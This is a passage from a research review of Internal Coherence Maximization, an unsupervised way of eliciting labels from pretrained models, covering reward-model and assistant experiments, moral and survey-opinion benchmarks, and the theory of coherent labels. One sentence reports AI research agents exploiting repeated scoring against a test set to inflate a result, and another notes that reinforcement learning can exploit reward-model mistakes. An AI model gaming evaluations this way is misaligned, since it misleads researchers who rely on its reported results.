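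One could test this by computing the mutual predictability of bootstrapped labels after each round. Scoring a finished set takes only one prompt per example, so this would take far less compute than ICM's search. If mutual predictability rose with accuracy and bootstrapped labels scored as high as ICM's, the two methods would probably be finding the same kind of labelling. If bootstrapped labels were just as accurate but much less predictable from one another, mutual predictability would look unnecessary.

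The comparison with ICM also needs a task on which the simple methods fall well short of golden labels. When a simple method already recovers 91% to 99% of the gap, a better one has little room to improve on it. Both methods would need the corrected prompts and a consistency rule that doesn't use golden labels. Until someone runs such a test, the most defensible position is that ICM's explicit score has not proved worth using on these benchmarks, and its value on harder tasks is unknown.

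Later research has mostly used bootstrapping. Canavan and colleagues chose it for their tests on harder datasets because its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce, though their blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), says only that the accuracy is "often" similar. Their results apply to ICM only if the two methods also fail in similar ways, and benchmarks on which both succeed can't show that.

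## Scaling up to reward models and chat assistants

Developers of commercial assistants buy large numbers of human preference labels, so a method that could replace those labels would be valuable. Wen and colleagues tested ICM as a replacement twice. In June 2025, they reported that an assistant trained without human labels beat one trained with them. In their January 2026 revision, they replaced that experiment with one on a stronger model, and the two assistants performed about equally well.

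The ordinary search does not suit the data used to train a commercial assistant. The comparisons are long, so few fit in a prompt. At 4,000 tokens each, a 200,000-token prompt could hold only 50. The search also labels comparisons one at a time, so a developer with thousands of chips could not use most of them.

### The first assistant

In the June 2025 experiment, the team got around these limits by using ICM on a small part of the data. They took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the preference data that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial chat model, and ignored the human labels. ICM labelled 6,000 of the comparisons, about 1.5%, with the question "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?" as the task description. The team trained an initial reward model on those labels, used its predictions of ICM's choices to label the rest, and trained the final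 reward model on the whole set.

The usual way to train a reward model converts the difference between two responses' scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into a probability. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the reward model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. Training widens the difference if the label favours A, and narrows or reverses it if the label favours B. The formula is the same whether the label came from a person or from ICM.

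The team tested its reward models on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and is right if the better one scores higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the benchmark has 2,985 prompts in four parts: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

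The reward model trained without human labels reached 75.0%, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the production labels. With this many prompts, sampling error alone would rarely produce a 2.8-point difference, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

The team then used each reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The production reward model of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, scored the unsupervised assistant's response higher than the other assistant's in 60% of cases.

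The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku performed far better than both assistants. The experiment therefore compared two sources of labels within a training procedure much weaker than Anthropic's real one, and it gives no reason to think ICM's labels would have improved the released model.

Both the labels and the reward model came from Claude 3 Haiku, an older model than the one the team trained as the assistant. Wen and colleagues call this mismatch an oversight, and there is some evidence that such mismatches do harm. Malik and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter assistant with 17 different reward models. When the reward model had a different starting point from the assistant, results fell significantly, even if that reward model scored well on benchmarks. Both starting points in that study descended from the same pretrained Llama model, so two generations of Claude may be a worse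 match. This mismatch affected both the supervised and unsupervised assistants, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but it may have widened the gap between them and the released model.

### Relabelling one fold at a time

The January 2026 version of the paper adds a form of ICM for long examples. It fine-tunes the model on the other labelled examples instead of putting them in the prompt. Predicting each of 5,000 labels from the other 4,999 would require fine-tuning 5,000 separate models, so Wen and colleagues leave out a whole group of examples at a time. One fine-tuned model can then predict hundreds of labels.

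Suppose there are 5,000 pairs of responses, and count each pair, in both orders, as one example. With ten groups, or folds, the procedure is:

1. The pretrained model labels all 5,000 pairs zero-shot.
2. A repair routine removes contradictions.
3. The program splits the pairs at random into ten folds of 500.
4. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the other nine folds (4,500 pairs). That copy relabels the 500 pairs left out, and the repair routine runs on the new labels.
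5. The program merges the ten relabelled folds into a new set of 5,000 and fine-tunes the model on it.

Steps 3 to 5 make up one round, and the developer decides how many rounds to run. Each new label is the one a model would predict from the labels in the other folds, so the labels should become easier to predict from one another.

A comparison and its reverse always go into the same fold. Otherwise, a copy could train on "A is better than B" and then label "B is better than A" by flipping the answer, without judging the responses.

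Each round takes ten training runs for the folds and one more for the merged set. The paper's text gives the number of fold runs as $|D|/F$, the number of examples divided by the number of folds, which would be 500 here. But the published algorithm trains once per fold, so the intended number must be ten. (The 500 is the number of pairs in a fold, and also the factor by which folds reduce the 5,000 runs of the exact method.) The ten copies can train at the same time. Together they process 45,000 pairs per pass through the data, and this total grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset.

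The repair routine is also simpler. The original computes the full score for every permitted combination of labels, which would now require fine-tuning a model for each combination. The new routine works on one consistency group at a time, a set of examples linked by a logical rule. It keeps the label to which the model gives the highest probability and changes the other labels in the group to agree with it. For example, if the model labels "A is better than B" True with a probability of 0.80 and "B is better than A" True with a probability of 0.65, the routine keeps the first label and changes the second to False.

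This works for pairs if the rule requires exactly one True. It can fail in larger groups because the routine compares each label only with the most confident one. Suppose the model is given three solutions to a math problem, with the answers 12, 15 and 18, and its most confident label is False for 12. Labelling 15 and 18 both True is consistent with that label, so the routine would keep both labels even though the two answers contradict each other.

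### What the approximation gives up

Leaving out 500 pairs instead of one matters little by itself, since each copy still trains on 90% of the labels. Dropping the score $U$ is a larger change. The fold version has no temperature, no $\alpha$, and no step that rejects a new label set if it is worse than the old one, so every round replaces the labels whether or not they have improved. In this form ICM is very close to bootstrapping with enforced consistency, so its results on production data are poor evidence that explicitly scoring mutual predictability helps.

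The procedure also begins by labelling every example zero-shot, a starting point from which the ordinary search often got stuck in a poor labelling. Relabelling corrects scattered mistakes much better than shared ones. If the pretrained model favours longer responses, for instance, the labels in all ten folds will reflect that preference. Each copy will learn it from nine folds and apply it when relabelling the tenth, and the merged labels may express it more strongly than before.

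The published algorithm has another problem from the second round onward. It starts each copy from the model that was fine-tuned on all 5,000 labels in step 5 of the previous round. Each copy has therefore already trained on the labels it is supposed to predict without having seen them, and it may simply repeat them. Starting each copy from the original pretrained weights would avoid this, and the team's software may well do so.

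### Reward models with 512 and 5,000 pairs

For the revised paper, Wen and colleagues trained reward models from two pretrained models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the much stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, on either ICM's labels or production-grade human labels. The table gives the reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Pretrained model | Training pairs | ICM's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
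| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 512 | 63% | about 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5,000 | 69% | slightly below ICM |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 512 | 74% | about 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5,000 | 79% | above ICM |

The team reported that ICM with 5,000 pairs beat 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. The two approximate figures assume these gains are percentage points. If the gains are relative differences, the figures would be about 60% and 75%.

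Wen and colleagues present this as a large advantage for ICM where human labels are scarce. ICM has about ten times as many pairs in this comparison, which is fair in one sense, because unlabelled pairs are cheap and expert labels may not be. But with 512 pairs each, ICM's labels and human labels were about equally good for Sonnet, so ICM's advantage for that model came from more data, not better labels.

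Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM kept a slight lead with Haiku but did worse with Sonnet. The team attributes the Sonnet result mainly to two difficult test sets, the hard chat questions and Math-debiased. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

RewardBench includes adversarial pairs, in which the worse response may look better. A reward model that scores near 50% on these pairs can't distinguish quality from the appearance of quality, the same failure that makes human feedback dangerous. On this evidence, ICM had not solved this problem for Sonnet, while a few thousand careful human labels had at least begun to.

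The results also complicate the claim that ICM improves with more capable models. ICM's accuracy rose by 10 or 11 points from Haiku to Sonnet, but with 5,000 pairs, accuracy with human labels rose more, so ICM fell behind only on the stronger model. Wen and colleagues find this unsurprising, since ICM cannot add abilities that the model lacks. They still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks. This is reasonable, since human labels would then be the less reliable source, but the results from Haiku and Sonnet do not support it.

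The team also expects ICM to keep improving beyond 5,000 pairs because unlabelled data is practically unlimited. It might, but the simple methods that nearly match ICM on benchmarks gained little or nothing from much larger training sets.

### The second assistant

The new assistant experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet throughout, which removed the mismatch. The team trained one reward model on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs and another on human labels, then trained an assistant against each for 250,000 episodes, where an episode is one scored answer. The team then had both assistants answer the prompts from RewardBench and scored the answers with the production reward model of Claude 4 Opus, Anthropic's larger model of the same generation.

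The two assistants had the same average score, but the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the production labels are especially good for math and code, where right and wrong are clearer. It may also matter that a person can run a program or spend an hour on a proof before labelling it, while ICM relies on single-token verdicts.

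The assistants tied even though the reward models did not, and other research suggests that such ties are common. Malik and colleagues found that all of their decent reward models produced about equally good assistants, as long as the starting points and training prompts matched. Those reward models' accuracies ranged from 49.8% to 68.5% on a benchmark where guessing gives 25%. For the best reward models of 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* even reports a negative correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the resulting assistants' quality. So the tie is good evidence that ICM's labels are adequate for this kind of training, but only weak evidence that they are as accurate as the human ones.

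The assistant also learned faster from the unsupervised reward model, about 2.5 times as fast on the two chat categories. One possible reason is that labels from Sonnet's own judgments are easier for Sonnet to learn to satisfy. Another is that the unsupervised reward model's scores may vary more between answers to the same prompt. Malik and colleagues cite work showing that training depends on this variation as well as on the reward model's accuracy. If all the answers get nearly the same score, the assistant has little to learn from. Comparing the spread of scores in the two reward models would be an easy way to test this.

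### A reward model as the judge

Both experiments used a reward model from Anthropic's ordinary production training as the final judge, which makes it hard to know what a higher score means.

The judge could be biased toward either assistant. It probably learned from human preference labels much like those used to train the supervised assistant, which would favour that assistant and make a tie more impressive for ICM. But reward models also inherit values from the pretrained models they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic value differences between reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma, and reproduced such differences in new reward models trained on the same amount of preference data from the same source. The judge and ICM's labels both come from pretrained Claude models, which may well share such biases, and training on human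 labels could have moved the supervised assistant away from them. In that case, the judge would favour the unsupervised assistant.

A more basic problem is that a judge trained on human approval is likely to miss the errors that people miss. The unsupervised assistant may have been more helpful in chat, or its answers may only have been more appealing. A program could have checked many of the math and code answers, but the experiment used the same judge for those, so even the finding that ICM did worse on these subjects depends on it.

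Reinforcement learning can also exploit mistakes in the reward model that trains the assistant. One commenter on the blog post by Wen and colleagues worried that an unsupervised reward model might be overconfident, and that training would then push the assistant toward answers with wrongly high scores. Another replied that multiplying all the scores by a constant should not make this worse, because the damage comes from rating bad answers above good ones. That is mostly right, but developers usually subtract a penalty when the assistant drifts too far from its starting point. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving that penalty, so overconfidence could matter if nobody adjusted for it. Ranking errors are still the greater danger, and rescaling the scores would not fix them.

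### Labels for a written constitution

The task description in the June experiment was a single question, so nearly all the decisions about good behaviour were left to the pretrained model's idea of "helpful, harmless, and honest". Wen and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that ICM gives people limited control over the resulting model. In the paper, they propose combining it with constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges responses against written principles. People would write the principles, ICM would label which of two responses follows them more closely, and a reward model trained on those labels would train the assistant.

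A constitution could help with preferences that ICM cannot discover by itself. ICM failed to find the preference for poems about the sun because the description mentioned only which poem was better. A constitution could state the preference for the sun, and the model would then only need to recognize the word "sun".

Real principles are rarely clear-cut. Suppose a constitution requires the assistant to respect users' autonomy. A user asks for help with a risky diet, and one response gives the plan with a warning while the other declines and suggests seeing a doctor. A model could label thousands of such pairs on the reading that autonomy means giving people what they ask for, or on the reading that it means protecting their long-term interests. The labels could be consistent and mutually predictable under either reading. ICM would tend towards whichever reading is more natural to the pretrained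 model, and the people who wrote the constitution may have meant the other one.

Wen and colleagues therefore want people to check that the model interprets the constitution as intended, perhaps with AI tools that help them find flaws in its judgments. People would then audit an interpretation instead of labelling thousands of responses. This should take less labour, but part of the original problem remains, because they would have to recognize a bad interpretation in cases that are hard for them to judge. In their ethics statement, they write that the assistant experiment demonstrates the combination empirically. The experiment does demonstrate training from ICM's labels, but it used a general request for helpfulness, which is much easier to interpret than a constitution with competing principles.

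### Later work at Anthropic and elsewhere

No laboratory appears to have announced that it trained a released model with ICM. Alizadeh and colleagues reused the June procedure in academic research, starting from 4,000 ICM labels for moral judgments.

The most informative follow-up from a laboratory is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, an Anthropic project in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with labels from a weak one. For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand, including a form of unsupervised elicitation that starts from zero-shot predictions. On a dataset of chat preferences, the best of the four recovered 23% of the gap between the accuracy of the weak model and that of the strong model trained on correct labels, so unsupervised elicitation recovered at most that much. This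 is far below the near-complete recovery on Alpaca. It doesn't contradict the experiments with Claude, though, because the strong model had only 4 billion parameters and the team had tried to make the data difficult.

One of the agents' own methods recovered 93% of the gap. It combined the weak labels with a CCS probe, then adjusted the strong model to give confident answers that stayed consistent when the two responses swapped places. ICM enforces the same symmetry on comparisons. The 93% figure is probably too high, because the agents could score predictions against the test set as often as they liked, and some exploited this.

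The team also tried one of the agents' other methods at production scale, on helpfulness data with Claude 4 Sonnet. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the pretrained model's preferences. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The pretrained model's preferences between the two responses, read from a single token, were too weak to correct the labels.

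ICM starts from the same kind of single-token verdict, and it reached 79% on RewardBench with the same pretrained model. ICM's repeated fine-tuning may strengthen initially weak preferences, or the responses in the production comparisons may be closer in quality than those in RewardBench. The team suspects that it failed to bring out what the model knew, and had not yet tried letting the model reason before choosing.

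## Eliciting moral judgments and the opinions of particular groups

Two teams have used ICM for moral judgments and political opinions, where the only standard is how some group of people answered. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested it on everyday morality and human rights. Mahbub, Pei and Feng used it to infer how people of a particular country, party or user type would respond. Both teams report that ICM's labels work about as well as human ones, but weaknesses in several of their comparisons affect what the results mean.

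### Everyday morality

Alizadeh and colleagues wanted to know whether a pretrained model already has moral judgment that developers could elicit instead of teaching. They used Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral at 7 billion, and OLMo2 at 13 billion. Their first benchmark, Norm Bank, collects crowdworkers' verdicts on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." The second, ETHICS, has separate tasks for common sense, duties, justice and utility.

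These benchmarks mostly measure agreement with a consensus. ETHICS used English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain, kept scenarios on which most of them agreed (four out of five, for example), and discarded ambiguous ones. Norm Bank includes the common-sense part of ETHICS, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent tests.

The team does not state which consistency rule it applied to the moral claims. Norm Bank contains pairs of logically linked statements, and a rule could be based on these. But the team drew its 2,024 claims at random from about 1.7 million, so the sample would contain only one or two complete pairs even if every claim had a partner. Unless the team sampled pairs on purpose, logical consistency can hardly have affected the results on this benchmark.

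On Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. With a zero-shot prompt, the smaller Llama scored barely above chance and the larger one about 75%. ICM also beat the chat versions of all four models, even when their prompts included many human-labelled examples. On ETHICS, the improvement over the zero-shot pretrained model depended heavily on the task. The table gives the accuracies stated in the paper's text, in percent.

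| ETHICS task | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 65 → 86 | – | 67 → 96 |
| Duties and justice | about 58 → 80 | under 80 → 94 | – |
| Utility | 52 → 60 | 76 → 82 | 49 → 60 |

The team attributes the poor results on utility to the difficulty of weighing outcomes. The answers may also be less obvious. In one question, the model must decide whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek was more pleasant because a little brother giggled or because he then napped without whining.

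Fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched or slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models on Norm Bank, and matched it on most ETHICS tasks. However, the team fine-tuned pretrained models on ICM's labels but chat models on the human labels, so the results mix the effect of the labels with the effect of the starting model.

The preprint also describes a reward model trained on about 199,000 Norm Bank examples, most of them labelled by an initial reward model that had learned from ICM's labels. It reached 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model, but the team does not explain who or what judged the comparisons. Alizadeh and colleagues left this experiment out of the version they published at a 2026 conference.

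### Human rights and social bias

The third benchmark combines 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The model makes an error whenever it fails to affirm a right. Alizadeh and colleagues report average error rates of 11.97% for the pretrained models, 9.85% for the chat models and 4.1% for ICM's labels. ICM reduced errors most for categories such as appearance, race and socioeconomic status, and least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

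They interpret this as a reduction in social bias, but the benchmark is unusually easy for a method that favours predictable labels. In one version, every statement describes an ideal world, and even those about harms are worded so that the correct label is True ("should not be held in slavery"). Labelling every statement True would therefore get a perfect score.

The other version describes the current world, and 7 of its 38 statements are about harms, such as being held in slavery. Labelling every statement True would get 18% of them wrong, so it can't explain a low error rate on this version. But a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the group and judging each statement only by the right or harm it mentions. Mutual predictability encourages this, because the same sentence appears 213 times with only the group changed. The pretrained and chat models, by contrast, judged each statement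 without seeing any others.

Some of the errors may not be bias. Nearly a third of the statements are about people from particular countries, such as the statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country. A model that answers False may be describing North Korean law rather than denying that North Koreans deserve this right. All the models made fewer errors when the statements used "should have", which fits this explanation, although the team takes it to mean that models have learned human aspirations against bias.

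### Predicting what a group would answer

Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to produce examples that show a model what a group thinks. They did not fine-tune the model on the labels. For survey questions, the procedure is:

1. A program turns each answer option into a claim, such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'."
2. It splits the questions into four folds. For each group and fold, a pretrained model labels the claims using the ICM search.
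3. The labelled claims from the other three folds go into the prompt of the chat version of the same model.
4. The chat model labels the claims in the remaining fold, and the team compares its answers with the survey.

They used pretrained models for the labels because they expected these to preserve more diverse values, and chat models for the final answers because chat models follow instructions better.

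GlobalOpinionQA has surveys from 13 countries, and OpinionQA has the views of American Democrats, Republicans and Independents. The task in Persona-Tailoring is to predict which of two responses a type of user would prefer, such as someone who wants short, factual answers or someone who wants an empathetic coach. OvertonBench scores longer answers from 0 to 5 on how well they represent a political group. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, as percent accuracy except on OvertonBench.

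| Dataset | No examples | ICM's labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 63.9 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| OpinionQA | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Persona-Tailoring | – | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| OvertonBench (0 to 5) | 3.79 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

ICM and golden labels perform about equally well on the first three datasets. Pei's thesis on the same project, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), reports 77.4% and 78.0% for Persona-Tailoring, so the figures differ more between write-ups than between the two kinds of label.

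The gains from examples depended on the labels, not just on showing the model the format. On GlobalOpinionQA, examples with random labels gave 61.4%, worse than no examples. This makes the dataset a better test of label quality than benchmarks such as Alpaca, where random labels did nearly as well as golden ones.

On OvertonBench, ICM raised the score for Republicans from 2.80 to 3.88, by far the largest gain, even though only 62.5% of its labels for that group were right. The score for Democrats was already 4.75 without examples and rose only to 4.80.

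### Coherence at equal accuracy

ICM's labels on GlobalOpinionQA averaged about 81% accuracy, yet they worked as well as golden labels. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence among the labels matters more than the accuracy of each one. To test this, they built control label sets that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, with the errors placed at random. Accuracy on the two survey datasets was about eight points lower with these sets than with ICM's. The appendix suggests a smaller drop on GlobalOpinionQA, where the results for the four folds average 71.7% for ICM and 67.0% for the control. Still, the control did worse in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

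The experiment shows that ICM's mistakes do less harm in a prompt than random ones. It doesn't show that coherence is the reason, because random errors differ from a model's own errors in at least two other ways:

- **Where they fall:** ICM's errors probably fall mostly on uncertain questions, while a random error can fall on an obvious one, such as whether most people in a country support equal rights for women.
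- **Whether the model already believes them:** if the model thinks that most Brazilians favour some policy, a wrong label to that effect tells it nothing new. The wrong label may do little harm because the model would have made the same mistake without it.

Wen and colleagues suggested something close to this second explanation after their similar experiment with randomly perturbed labels.

Research on noisy labels confirms that two label sets with the same accuracy can have quite different effects, but often finds systematic errors more harmful than random ones. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, trained medical image classifiers on labels from a vision-language model and on labels with the same rate of random errors. Classifiers trained on the model's labels did worse on tissue slides and skin images, by about 0.08 to 0.20 in AUROC (the chance of ranking a random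 positive case above a random negative one). They did better on chest X-rays, by 0.03 to 0.04, because even a rough label of "abnormal" carried information about many diseases.

In theory, random errors can be less harmful in training because they have no consistent direction and so tend to cancel out over many examples. Burns and colleagues argued that, with enough data, a strong model should be able to recover from completely unpredictable errors but may copy errors that are easy to predict. *SIMIT* (2026), a method by which vision-language models improve themselves, rests on the similar argument that training reinforces a model's existing mistakes when the labels are wrong on the same questions as the model.

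Both ICM controls put the labels in prompts, where the model sees perhaps dozens of examples. Random errors cancel out less in so few examples than in the thousands of labels used for fine-tuning, which is ICM's main use. Coherent errors may therefore be less harmful than random ones in prompting but not in fine-tuning.

Even in prompts, random label errors do not always reduce accuracy much. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that Llama 2's accuracy in classifying film reviews by sentiment stayed fairly constant until about 60% of the examples had random labels. If the two labels were equally common, about 30% of the labels were wrong at that point, more than in the GlobalOpinionQA control. The model's confidence in the correct answers fell much sooner. Llama 2 hardly needed examples to understand this easy task, whereas a model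 asked about opinion in Jordan or Pakistan probably relies on them more.

A better control would keep the logical rules intact and put the errors on the questions where the model is least certain. If accuracy then returned to ICM's level, the placement of the errors would explain the result. If accuracy stayed low, the case for coherence would be much stronger.

### Countries and models for which ICM did poorly

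Results differed greatly between groups, which the averages don't show. ICM improved accuracy little or not at all for Nigeria, Russia and Independents (on OpinionQA), and reduced it for Brazil. The published percentages suggest that each country had about 100 labels. If the test sets were of similar size, each country's accuracy has a sampling error of 4 to 5 points, so a small gain or loss for one country may be noise.

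Mahbub and colleagues suspect that ICM does worst for populations that appear little in the pretraining data. This is plausible for Nigeria, but it doesn't fit all the results. The labels for Mexico and Turkey were about 86% accurate, compared with 83.5% for Britain, which the team lists among the three countries with the lowest initial test accuracy. ICM may struggle with Independents because people who share only the lack of a party have no typical view for the model to learn.

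Smaller models also recovered less. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest Llama matched golden labels, while the others recovered roughly half to two-thirds of the gain from golden labels. With OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, ICM's examples gave worse results than no examples on three of the four datasets. The team concludes that ICM needs a pretrained model with enough latent knowledge of people's values.

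*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against that explanation. It tested pretrained and chat models on 59 questions about economics from an American survey, using two tasks. In the first, a model answers as a member of a group, and in the second, it estimates how the whole group would answer. The pretrained OLMo-3-7B was the best of the six models at the first task. At the second, both it and its chat version did slightly worse than a guess that divides the answers equally among the options. ICM asks what the majority would say, which is closer to the second task, so OLMo-3-7B may have the relevant knowledge but be unable to express it in this form.

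The same results raise doubts about using pretrained models for the labels. Pretrained models produced more realistic individual answers, but chat models were usually better at estimating a group's answers, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger chat model, was better still. On average, about 14% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the survey, compared with 27% for the equal guess. A developer who only needs to know what a group thinks might do better to ask a stronger model directly than to run ICM on a weaker one.

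### Asking people about the uncertain questions

As a remedy, Mahbub and colleagues propose asking people a few well-chosen questions. After an ordinary search, a program finds the label with the lowest log probability given all the others. A person supplies the correct answer, the program fixes it in place, and the search runs again. In the experiment, this happened once in each fold, so each country needed four human labels.

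The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the questions. "Active learning" picks the questions on which the prompted model's predictions are least confident. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Questions chosen by | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM's uncertainty | 76 | 61 | 70 |
| Active learning | 72 | 54 | 37 |
| Random choice | 61 | 54 | 42 |

Nigeria had the largest gain, but its size is unclear. The team describes a gain of more than 30 points from a starting accuracy of about 50%. If accuracy ended at 70%, a start near 50% would make the gain only about 20 points, while a 33-point gain would mean that ICM started at 37%, well below chance. The figures would be consistent if the gain were a relative increase of 33%, from about 53% to 70%.

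The accuracy of the Nigerian labels rose from 77% to 92%, even though four answers can directly correct only a few of about 100 labels. The new answers may have changed how the model predicts Nigerian opinion and so corrected many other labels. The second search may also have gone better by chance. All the searches used the same random seed, so repeating them with other seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

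The other ten countries had no statistically significant change. They include Russia and Brazil, where ICM had failed, so the remedy did not fix those two cases.

The experiment used survey data to simulate the human answers. In practice, one Nigerian could report a personal opinion but might not know what most Nigerians think, so getting the correct label would take a small poll for each question. Four polls are still much cheaper than a full survey, and the method could save a lot of work if the gains hold up.

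### What a majority answer leaves out

Suppose that 55% of people in one country and 95% in another favour a policy. The claim that a country favours the policy is labelled True for both, because a majority in each agrees. A model can therefore label both claims correctly without learning that nearly half of the first country disagrees. If a developer used these labels to make an assistant speak for each country, the assistant could present a narrow majority as a unanimous view.

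Language models are known to get the differences between groups wrong, but researchers disagree about the direction:

- *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports exaggeration. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers.
- *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports flattening. The differences between groups in a typical model's answers were only about a fifth as large as the real ones, and the models missed 55% of the differences found in the surveys.
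- Grief-Albert and colleagues found both. Pretrained models reduced the differences to about 70% of their real size, and chat models roughly doubled them.

These studies used different models, prompts and measures, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. Flattening and exaggeration can both leave the majority answer unchanged, so a test that scores only the majority answer could miss both. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that prompt changes that improve predictions of individuals' answers can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate.

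Matching the majority shows that a model can predict something about a group. This can help an assistant explain how Republicans see a question or adapt to a user who likes short answers. But a model may not act on the views it can predict. For example, it might know what most Indonesians think about a law and still ignore this when it advises an Indonesian user.

A survey answer is also only indirect evidence of a person's values. Two people may oppose the same law, one because it restricts freedom and the other because it costs too much, and they would want different things from an assistant. *What are human values* (2024) tried to uncover such reasons by having a language model interview 500 Americans about divisive topics such as abortion. The participants then judged which values were wisest. 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the outcome was fair even if their own value had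 not won. ICM has no step in which the people whose views it infers can reject a label or correct the reasons behind it.

ICM also cannot decide which group's majority opinion should count. The moral benchmarks' creators decided this when they chose the crowdworkers and discarded cases on which the crowdworkers disagreed. In the surveys, the researchers decided it by naming a country or party in each claim. If an assistant serves both Democrats and Republicans, ICM can give it a coherent set of labels for each party, but the developer still has to decide what the assistant should do when the two sets conflict.

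## Why mutually predictable labels can be correct

ICM never compares a label with the facts. If its labels are accurate anyway, correct labellings must be easier for the pretrained model to predict than wrong ones. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Tianyi Qiu and three coauthors try to explain when this happens. They treat ICM, bootstrapping and debate as ways to search for a set of answers that is probable as a whole under a pretrained model. They prove that such a search can help a learner that also has some correct labels, but offer only a conjecture for ICM, which has none.

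### The probability of a whole set of answers

Put $N$ labelled examples in some order. The coherence of the labels is

$$\chi = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 P\big(y_n \mid x_n,\ \text{examples } 1 \text{ to } n-1\big)$$

Coherence conditions each label only on the earlier ones, whereas mutual predictability, written here with the same logarithm, conditions it on all the others:

$$\mathcal{P} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 P\big(y_n \mid x_n,\ \text{all examples except } n\big)$$

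The product of the probabilities in the first formula is the joint probability of all the labels, by the chain rule. Coherence is therefore the logarithm of that joint probability, and the order of the examples doesn't affect it. The product in the second formula is not a joint probability, because each label is used to predict the others and is also predicted from them.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with sauces. Suppose a model has to predict what someone puts on burgers and on fries, and it gives the combinations these probabilities:

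| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Something else on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Something else on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise is the least likely answer to each question taken separately, at 0.30 against 0.35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. A model that answered the two questions separately would miss this combination. One unlabelled question can therefore help a model answer another, because the model uses its information about which answers go together only when it considers the questions jointly.

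Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain self-improvement differently, as "sharpening", in which a model shifts probability towards answers to which it already assigns high probability. Sharpening each sauce question separately would never lead to mayonnaise. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, develop another theory based on coherence.

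### Rare answers that support each other

In the sauce example, mutual predictability also favours mayonnaise. When both answers are mayonnaise, each makes the other certain, so the score is 0, the highest possible. When the answers are mustard and ketchup, each makes the other only 50% likely, so the score is −2.

Suppose 1% of people put jam on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. The probability of each of the four combinations without mayonnaise then falls from 0.175 to 0.1725 to keep the total at 1.

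| Answers | Joint probability | Coherence | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both | 0.30 | −1.74 | 0 |
| Mustard and ketchup | 0.1725 | −2.54 | −2 |
| Jam on both | 0.01 | −6.64 | 0 |

Jam on both has by far the lowest coherence in the table, yet it ties for the best mutual predictability. Coherence includes a 6.64-bit penalty for predicting the first jam answer without any help, and the second answer then adds no penalty. Mutual predictability leaves out the first penalty, just as it didn't reflect how implausible the two near-identical statements about honesty were. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to belief systems whose beliefs support one another, since the support may be circular.

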